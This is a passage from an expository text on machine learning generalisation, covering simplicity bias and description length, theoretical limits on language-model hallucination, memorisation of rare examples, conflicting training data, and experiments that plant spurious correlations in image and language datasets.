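The results on starvation and XOR concern the order in which a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts which rule a network will use after training on a given number of examples. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose you want to send someone the labels of a dataset, and they already have the inputs. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, then only the information needed to correct its predictions. Under this principle, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

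A label to which the rule gave probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to send: 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. Leaving out the cost of noise, which no rule can avoid, the expected cost for N examples is

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess is how much worse the rule does than the true probabilities would. As the dataset grows, the first term stays fixed and the second increases, so the advantage shifts from simple rules to accurate ones.

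Marty and colleagues consider three kinds of rule. A shortcut is simple but only roughly right. The robust rule uses the core feature. The third and most complex kind also identifies the setting an example comes from, such as a particular hospital, and applies whatever pattern holds there. It fits the source data best but can fail in a new setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.30 bits per example, the robust rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per example, and the setting-based rule takes 10,000 bits however many examples there are.

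| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Setting-based rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Robust rule |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Robust and setting-based rules tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 | Setting-based rule |

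The robust rule needs the fewest total bits only between 3,600 and 180,000 examples. Each limit is the difference in fixed bits between the two rules being compared, divided by the difference in the bits they waste per example: 900/0.25 and 9,000/0.05. A more accurate shortcut takes more data to displace. If the shortcut wasted only 0.10 bits per example, the robust rule would need 18,000 examples to overtake it. If the shortcut wasted no more than the robust rule, no amount of data would be enough. This is the case in the scanner example, because "portable means ill" is both simpler and more accurate at the first hospital.

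To test the prediction, the team trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, again using images with a colour and, in some runs, a pattern in the last column of pixels. In one set-up, shape always predicted the label and colour did so 75% of the time, so colour was the shortcut. In the other, colour alone did not help predict the label and shape was right 85% of the time. The pattern showed which of two settings an image came from. Pattern and colour together determined the recorded label exactly, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them.

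Nobody can directly count the bits in the rule a network has learned, so Marty and colleagues estimated them by prequential coding. In this method, a network trains on the first examples, predicts the next block, trains again with that block included, and so on. The estimate is the extra loss the network accumulates before it reaches its final accuracy. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), this method suits neural networks because their number of parameters is a poor guide to their complexity. Marty and colleagues made a separate estimate for each feature, using data in which only that feature was informative, and calculated where the rule needing the fewest bits should change. They then trained networks on the full data at many sizes, shuffled one feature at a time among the test images, and noted when a different feature began to matter most.

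Networks switched from colour to shape as the data grew, and they switched sooner when the researchers made colour less reliable. In the set-up with patterns, reliance on shape peaked at medium data sizes and then fell as the networks began to use the patterns. A larger set of patterns delayed that second switch. Across all variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

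This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but it doesn't show that networks compress data. The experiment in effect measured how many examples a network needed to learn each feature alone. The result therefore shows that networks' learning speed on each feature alone predicts which one they will use when both are present. The experiment also used only small networks with two hidden layers, because estimating these numbers meant training many networks from scratch.

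### Where real networks depart from the account

An ideal compressor would always find the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the bits needed to state the rule, but gradient descent may not. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a feature that was right 95% of the time, although they had enough data to learn perfect ones. This result doesn't strictly contradict the compression account, since a rule can be learnable from a given number of examples and still take more bits to state than it saves.

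In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on real images in which fine texture carries most of the information, including tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. The networks relied mostly on a few coarse components, such as shading. Deleting those components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on test images from the same source as the training images. This gain is harder to explain by compression, because deleting information should hardly help an ideal compressor. Any rule that works on the reduced images also works on the full ones with an added first step that removes the coarse components, and describing that step takes few bits.

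The account also assumes that each rule uses its own features and that the learner drops one rule when it adopts another. Marty and colleagues saw gradual rather than sudden changes, and their networks probably mixed features near the switching point. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated network kept its shortcut even after it had learned XOR.

The order of examples can matter as well as the size of the dataset. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort drawings of bugs by a rule that had two exceptions, and the researchers trained a network on each person's exact sequence of examples. The odds of moving from the simple rule to the rule with its exceptions were 2.2 times higher when the exceptions started rare and became common than under the other two orders. The formula has no term for order and no separate term for model size, although experiments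 with planted correlations have found that larger models can rely more on shortcuts.

The number of bits a learner needs to encode a rule depends on what it already knows. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data lowers this number for complex rules. If it cut the robust rule in the table from 1,000 bits to 300, the learner would switch from the shortcut to that rule at 800 examples instead of 3,600. But pretraining could also lower the number for the setting-based rule. If that rule took 2,000 bits, the learner would switch to it from the robust rule at 34,000 examples instead of 180,000.

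### When more data from the same source helps

Whether more source data narrows the source–target gap depends on which rules are competing. More data helps when the core feature fits the source better than the shortcut does, but the network has not yet seen enough examples for that better fit to outweigh the core feature's greater difficulty. The data must include minority examples, because without them the shortcut makes no mistakes for the core feature to correct. More data does not help in this way when the shortcut fits as well or better. It does harm when it lets the network learn details of the setting that fewer examples could not have taught it. In that case, a small dataset can act like a penalty on complexity, as it did for Marty and colleagues' networks, which used shape most at medium dataset sizes.

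Developers usually can't calculate these limits, because they don't know the competing rules or how many bits each would take. But they can change the mix of the data as well as the amount. In the formula, collecting from more varied settings makes the shortcut waste more bits per example, so the model needs fewer examples to learn the robust rule. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports results that fit this prediction. It compared reward models that judge answers about images, trained on three preference datasets, and the largest dataset produced the best results on unfamiliar data. When the researchers cut that dataset down to remove its size advantage, models trained on it still generalised better than those trained on the other two. They attribute the difference mainly to how strongly each dataset links the preferred answer to clues in the text or the image alone, though the datasets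 may differ in other ways too.

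## What theory says about missing and conflicting examples

Theorists can work out how a language model would handle incomplete and contradictory data if it fitted its training text as well as possible. It would invent answers to some questions that the text leaves open, and it would give each conflicting answer about as often as it appears in the text.

### Making a statement and judging one

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on how often hallucinations occur in a base model, which is a model that has finished pretraining but has had no post-training. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the model can't have copied its false statements. *Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy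 incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The proof links generating text to an easier task, judging whether a text is valid. Take a large set of plausible texts, each either valid or false. In the judging test, half the items are valid texts, which appear as often as in the training source. The other half are false texts, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1 divided by the number of false texts, and otherwise rejects it. Then

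error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid texts ÷ false texts) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. The ratio of distinct right texts to distinct wrong ones is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates the texts it would accept and how often those texts occur in the source.

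The limit holds because both ways of misjudging a text lead the model to generate false texts. If the model accepts a false text, it generates that text with a probability above the threshold. The text's share of the test is only half the threshold, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate. If the model rejects valid texts that are common in the source, a calibrated model must generate rejected texts as often as they appear in the source. Few of these generated texts can be valid, because there are few valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a low probability, so the rest are false.

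### The birthday case

Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training text includes 800 of those birthdays. A model that fits the text well gives those 800 correctly. It has also learned that a sentence about a birthday contains a date, but nothing in the text favors any date for the other 200 people, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability.

In the judging test, the model rejects every date for those 200 people, including the right one. Their true birthdays make up 20% of the valid items, or 10% of the test. The model is calibrated, so the lower limit on its error rate is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, just under 20%, because it guesses one date in 365 correctly for these people.

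In practice, nobody knows how many birthdays a corpus lacks. The theorem estimates this from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you set aside one training example at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared nowhere else. This share therefore estimates how often the next example would contain a new fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may still have memorised the once-seen birthdays correctly, since their share is only used to estimate how many others are missing.

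The full theorem, which includes prompts and the answer "I don't know", gives a limit that holds with 99% probability. For N training examples about birthdays, it is

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a model is perfectly calibrated and the once-seen share is 20%, the limit is 18.0% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with one million, so the "20%" in the simple version is a large-sample approximation. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated method can keep its error rate close to the once-seen share, so no general theorem could set a much higher limit.

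### What the limit assumes

The limit applies only to arbitrary facts, meaning that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. If parents named their children after the saint of the day, a model could work out some birthdays it had never seen from the children's names. The limit is also uninformative about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as national capitals, which base models seldom get wrong.

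Some hallucinations must have other causes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved an earlier version of the limit, points out that most books and articles appear many times in a large corpus. Missing data therefore can't easily explain why models invent references. More likely, the models can't store or retrieve all the references in their training text.

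The limit also depends on calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. The cross-entropy loss for a text is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model generates the texts above its threshold too rarely. Slightly raising the probabilities of all those texts, and lowering the rest to compensate, would then reduce the average loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such improvement is possible, so δ is zero. This argument requires that the model be flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training get close to a minimum.

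*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the previous item. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay so far below the once-seen share. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

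Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that puts extra probability on facts it has learned has less left for invented ones.

### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates, because it answers only from a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The system is a poor model of ordinary text, so its δ is large and the limit still holds. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a base model learns to abstain where the writers did, and the writers could answer questions that the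 model can't.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave a little.

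They propose the *open-rubric* test, in which each question includes the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability c earns c − (1 − c)L points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. When there is no penalty, the instructions are to make a best guess.

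Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Stating the rule reversed their order on accuracy:

| Scoring rule | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Not stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Stated, no penalty | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Stated, no penalty | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

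They also tested, on four larger models, a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised the score, from 0.05 to 0.28, when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the model. The method therefore looks worthwhile because of the penalty itself, not because the model was told about it.

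Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra step, so they would have done better by never answering. Users also rarely say how bad a mistake would be. The experiments show that scoring rules affect which models and methods look best, but the team did not train models under different scoring rules, so we can't conclude from the results that accuracy scores caused the models to guess.

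### When memorising rare examples helps

Once-seen examples also matter when a model must always answer, as most image classifiers do. Memorising them may look like overfitting, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that even the best possible learner may need to do it. Feldman measures memorisation as the difference that one example makes to its own prediction:

memorisation = P(model gives the recorded label, trained with the example) − P(same, trained without it)

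The average of this number over the training set has the same expected value as the generalisation gap. So if low error requires memorisation, the best model will have a large gap.

In this argument, the data is a mixture of many types, such as a certain species of bird photographed from below. A learner can't label a type reliably until it has seen an example. Among n training examples, some types appear exactly once. If such a type makes up about 1/n of the source, it will probably come up again, and memorising its label will help. If it is a thousand times rarer, memorising its label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner must memorise both to get the benefit.

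Feldman proved that

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 types that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. τ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A learner that ignores these examples and guesses among ten classes gets nine in ten of them wrong. This adds about 0.47 × 17% × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. If every type were either common or extremely rare, ignoring the once-seen examples would add almost no error.

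The argument also applies to some wrong labels. When a type has only one example, its recorded label is worth memorising as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If there are many examples of the type, the others show which label is right, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how well the theory fits typical datasets.

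Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and comparing those that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equal number of random pictures. The difference is small, but removing the memorised pictures did more harm even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

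Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test pictures, about 2.6% of the test set, for which a single training picture made a large difference. In most of these pairs, the two pictures looked alike, as the theory predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Methods that limit memorisation, such as some privacy protections, should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare types of example. Those types may be the groups that the training data already under-represent.

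### Fitting a mixture of answers

Now suppose the training documents do answer a question but disagree. A share q of them give answer A and the rest give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average cross-entropy loss in bits is

loss = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − p)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in the documents, regardless of which answer is true. If 70 of 100 documents say A, the loss is 0.88 bits at p = 70%, 1.10 bits at 90% and 2.00 bits at 99%, because a model that is nearly sure of A has a high loss on the 30 documents that say B.

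If A is true and the model picks answers at random according to its probabilities, it will be wrong 30% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will say A every time, and the 30 false documents won't change its answer. The true answer can be the most likely even when fewer than half of the documents give it. If 40% give the true answer and six false answers have 10% each, the model will still choose the true one. But if the other 60% all give the same false answer, the model will choose that answer instead.

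This can make a model seem to prefer the truth when it only reproduces frequencies. Suppose half of the documents are right and the rest are split evenly among N false answers. Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that a model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer N times the probability of any single false one. A fairer test compares the right answer with all the false ones together, and such a model scores exactly 50% on it.

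### How a conflict becomes a dependence on tone

The mixture result applies separately to every kind of context that the model can recognise. Suppose 60 of the 100 documents are formal and 40 are informal:

| Documents | Say A | Say B | Best-fitting probability of A | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 formal | 54 | 6 | 90% | A |
| 40 informal | 16 | 24 | 40% | B |
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | A |

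A model that uses tone has an average loss of 0.67 bits, compared with 0.88 for one that ignores it. If the first model always gives the most likely answer, it outputs A for a formal question and B for an informal one, so the conflicting data has made its answers depend on tone.

If A is true whatever the tone, the model that uses tone fits the documents better but gives worse answers. It is wrong on every informal question, while the model that ignores tone is always right. Informal questions make up 40% of the total if users write in the same mix of tones as the documents, and all of it if users always write informally. Testing on new documents from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the most likely answer agrees with 78% of them when the model uses tone and only 70% when it doesn't. Relying on tone as a shortcut in this way is overfitting in the broad sense.

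Using tone is not always a mistake, though, because informal writers may use a word in another sense, so that both answers are right in their own setting. The loss is the same whether or not they do, and the documents alone may not show which is true.

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the amount of data showing the dependence also affects whether a network learns it. Using tone saves about 21 bits over these 100 documents, which may be less than the extra rule takes to encode. If the same split holds across 10,000 documents on many questions, the saving is about 2,100 bits. A link between tone and error across a whole corpus is therefore much more likely to affect a model than a disagreement over one fact. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models with conflicting knowledge followed the more formal or better-written source.

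### From an ideal learner to a trained one

These calculations describe a learner that reaches the lowest loss or is at least calibrated, but real training can stop short of that. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports nearly equal probabilities for two conflicting answers after fine-tuning (0.43 and 0.41 in the language model GPT-2 XL). Krestnikov's models, however, sometimes departed from the frequencies in their training text.

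The calculations also assume that the learner can recognize when two passages concern the same fact. The once-seen-fact theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. A network that doesn't connect two wordings of a repeated fact may treat it as two rare facts. It may also fail on a fact it has seen if a question reverses the order used in the text. Counting facts in a corpus therefore can't show how many a particular model lacks. Researchers have to test the model with different wordings of each question.

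## Experiments that plant a false correlation

Researchers can plant a shortcut in training data to test whether it causes a model's errors. They build a training set in which a known feature usually goes with the right answer, train a model on it, and test the model on cases where the feature points to the wrong answer. They can then make the shortcut stronger or weaker, retrain, and see whether the errors change. This gives better evidence of cause than an audit. But the experimenter decides how strong the shortcut is and how hard the true rule is to learn, so the results don't show how often real training data have the same properties.

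### Waterbirds and CelebA

Many of these experiments use the image collections Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds contains birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of forest or open water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in the training images the background usually matches the bird. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the shortcut is gender, because very few of the men are blond. Nobody planted that correlation, but CelebA has labels for both hair colour and gender, so researchers can study it in the same way.

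Two possible answers and two values of the shortcut feature make four groups:

| Dataset | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land, waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Non-blond men, blond women | Blond men, non-blond women |

The smallest group in the Waterbirds dataset is waterbirds on land, and the smallest in CelebA is blond men. Each makes up about 1% of its dataset's training images. Blond men are CelebA's only scarce group, since non-blond women are common.

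In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) first trained models of different sizes in the ordinary way. The lowest average error was 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, but worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

The team then *upweighted* the scarce groups, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups had the same total weight. An image from a group with 1% of the data counts 50 times as much as one from a group with half of it. On CelebA, they trained a standard image network at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

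| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training images | 0% | Rises to over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Best small classifier (90 combinations) | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Classifiers that fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large one. The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training pictures.

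To check that the shortcut was responsible, Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority group. The shortcut features were much less noisy than the core features. The largest models again had a higher error on the worst group, about 55% compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with pure noise, or made the majority and minority groups the same size, large models did best.

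### Why discarding data worked and upweighting did not

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a model large enough to fit every example tends towards the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the scanner example, "portable means ill" is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 training scans and the lung rule is wrong on 150. A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the exceptions, but the scanner rule leaves fewer to memorise.

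| Training data | Weighted error: scanner rule | Weighted error: lung rule | Exceptions: scanner rule | Exceptions: lung rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scans | 10% | 15% | 100 | 150 |
| All 1,000, each minority scan counted nine times | 50% | 15% | 100 | 150 |
| 200 scans, 50 from each group | 50% | 15% | 100 | 30 |

A small model can't memorise many exceptions, so it learns the rule with the lower weighted error. Upweighting therefore moves it to the lung rule. Upweighting has little effect on a large model, because the loss on a memorised scan is so close to zero that multiplying it by nine barely changes it. Discarding majority scans works on both kinds of model, because it removes most of the scans on which the lung rule fails and none of those on which the scanner rule fails.

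The team proved a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its inputs were one core feature, one shortcut feature and many noise features, which the classifier could use to memorise single examples. Training with almost no penalty on weight size leads to the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data with a given margin. Memorising examples makes the weights larger. If the classifier relies on the shortcut, their squared size grows with the number of minority examples, but if it relies on the core feature, it grows with the size of the whole dataset. Worst-group error is at least two thirds when the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut. Without the noise features, upweighting can keep that error below a quarter. Upweighting can't help once the model fits all the training data,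 because it doesn't change which classifier has the smallest weights.

The proof depends on the core feature being noisier than the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the core feature in real images may be accurate but harder to learn, and that simplicity bias, rather than noise, could then favour the shortcut.

Discarding data did work on the real images. The researchers removed pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted small network. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%, both much higher than the 4.6% from ordinary training, so the better result for blond men came with more mistakes overall.

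### Later tests of size and balance

Larger models did worse on the scarce groups only when the researchers gave those groups more weight in training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language models under ordinary training. Increasing model size generally didn't raise the error on the worst group. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size, so the extra size may have helped only because of pretraining.

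Upweighting can also work on a large network if training stops early. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that its best upweighted CelebA model had trained for only three passes. Training drew images at random, with each group equally likely, so by then it had used only 44% of the majority images and stopping early in effect discarded the rest. Subsampling, which discards images before training, gave steadier results over long training.

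Discarding data may also help because larger samples contain more extreme examples, an explanation that doesn't involve memorisation. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, studied linear classifiers that put their boundary midway between the nearest examples of two classes. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. If the classes have those sizes, the boundary lies about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Making the classes equal in size removes the shift. The theory predicts no benefit when the data have a hard limit, because the extremes of large and small samples are then about equally far from the mean. Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the result to unequal groups within a class and found support for it on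 Waterbirds and CelebA. Both explanations come from proofs about linear classifiers, so they may not fully explain why deep networks benefit.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that ordinary training still produces models that rely on planted shortcuts, especially when the correlation is stronger. The effect was milder when the shortcut was complex, such as gender in CelebA, as simplicity bias would predict.

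### When a stronger shortcut helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, had the most trouble learning the true rule when the data were balanced so that a shortcut was uninformative. Each example was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to say whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. It gave the right answer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples.

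Chou and Hoang trained each network 30 times from different random starts, making 15,000 passes through the data each time. During training, they checked the network on 2,048 test examples for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. They counted a run as a success if the network got all of them right at any check.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
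| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When the shortcut was 90% reliable, transformers of every design tested learned it early. The one-layer networks almost always kept using it, while many two-layer networks later learned to add all five numbers.

Chou and Hoang explain the recovery by *shortcut saturation*. As in gradient starvation, the majority examples hardly change the network once it answers them confidently. But the network still gets the minority examples wrong, so they continue to produce large gradients. With enough capacity, the network can learn the true rule from those gradients. At 50%, the shortcut has no predictive value, so the network never learns it and saturation never begins.

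The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar doesn't rule out such a recovery, because it doesn't cover a fixed minority share such as 10%.

The gradient measurements are weaker evidence for saturation than they may seem. With a 90% shortcut, the average gradient from minority examples was about 17 times as large as that from majority examples in two-layer, two-head networks. But it was also about nine times as large in one-layer, one-head networks, which never found the true rule. We would expect a ratio of nine in any network that has stopped changing, because the gradients from nine majority examples then cancel the gradient from each minority example. The figure of 17 was measured at the end of training, after most of the two-layer networks had found the true rule, so it can't show what led them to find it. Chou and Hoang say that their evidence is correlational and that they have not tested the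 mechanism by intervening in it.

The shortcut may also have helped by getting the network to learn whether one number is odd, which is part of the solution. The largest number and the sum are both odd or both even whenever the other four numbers add up to an even number, so the true rule is the shortcut plus a correction. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this idea. Networks trained with the 90% shortcut represented whether numbers were odd much more clearly, even while they still relied on the shortcut.

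In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) ran a similar experiment in which the shortcut could not be part of the solution. The true rule and the shortcut each depended on whether a count was odd or even, but they used separate inputs. The network learned the true rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. Raising the shortcut's reliability had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which training took much longer. Given an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly even with a shortcut that was 99% reliable.

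### Does the newer result contradict the older one?

The two results can both be true, because the networks faced different difficulties. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, the core feature was easy to use but noisy, so relying on it meant memorising many exceptions. In Chou and Hoang's task, the true rule has no exceptions, while the 90% shortcut has about 1,640. If networks learn the rule with the fewest exceptions, they should learn the true rule whatever the ratio, provided that training can find it.

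When the data were balanced, the two-layer networks often failed to learn the sum because it was hard, not because they followed the shortcut, which was useless there. With numbers only up to 10, the task was easier, and two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio, including 50%. On CelebA, networks could already learn hair colour from a small balanced set, so they did not need a shortcut to get started.

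Chou and Hoang also didn't test subsampling, which balances a dataset by discarding majority examples. Their balanced training sets were as large as their other training sets, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' balanced sets were less than a twentieth of the original size. Chou and Hoang's results therefore don't show that subsampling would have failed on the number task, or that a developer should leave a real dataset unbalanced.

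Imbalance also helped in three variants of the task that changed the shortcut, the rule or both. In one, the rule was the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. The shortcut would be right a third of the time by chance, so it is informative when it is right either more or less often than that. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none at 33%, and in 90% at 50%.

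A second layer helped less consistently. When the shortcut was instead the remainder of the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%. Success was also sometimes temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs on the original task reached a perfect score at the 90% ratio, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

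### Planted shortcuts in language models

Language models can learn a planted shortcut without losing much accuracy on ordinary tests. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, 75% of which had C as the right answer. The model used COCONUT, a method of reasoning through internal vectors instead of written words. Its accuracy on validation questions fell only slightly, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model.

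*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted correlations of different strengths in the training data of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people absent from that data. Models trained on stronger correlations gave this answer less often for absent people and had worse recall of people who were in the data. Larger models in this range did no better.

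Shortcuts in text can involve sentence patterns as well as particular words or answer positions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a subject area and a sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may have understood the question, or it may have learned that questions with this pattern ask for a country. The team reports that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question that imitates the pattern.

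To plant such a link, Shaib and colleagues took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database based on Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague (one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another) so that it wouldn't reveal the subject. They used the resulting 21,606 examples, which covered 10,225 subjects, to fine-tune models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters from OLMo-2, a family of open language models.

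They then tested each fact both in its own pattern and in one from another subject area. They also changed the wording in four ways. These are the scores of the 13-billion-parameter model, where 1 means that every answer was right:

| Wording | Own pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Words of opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
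| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that the model's answers depended heavily on the sentence pattern. The smallest model fell about as much, from 0.93 to 0.42, so greater size didn't remove the dependence. Substituting words of opposite meaning made no difference in the model's own pattern, which suggests that the meaning of the sentence had little effect on its answers.

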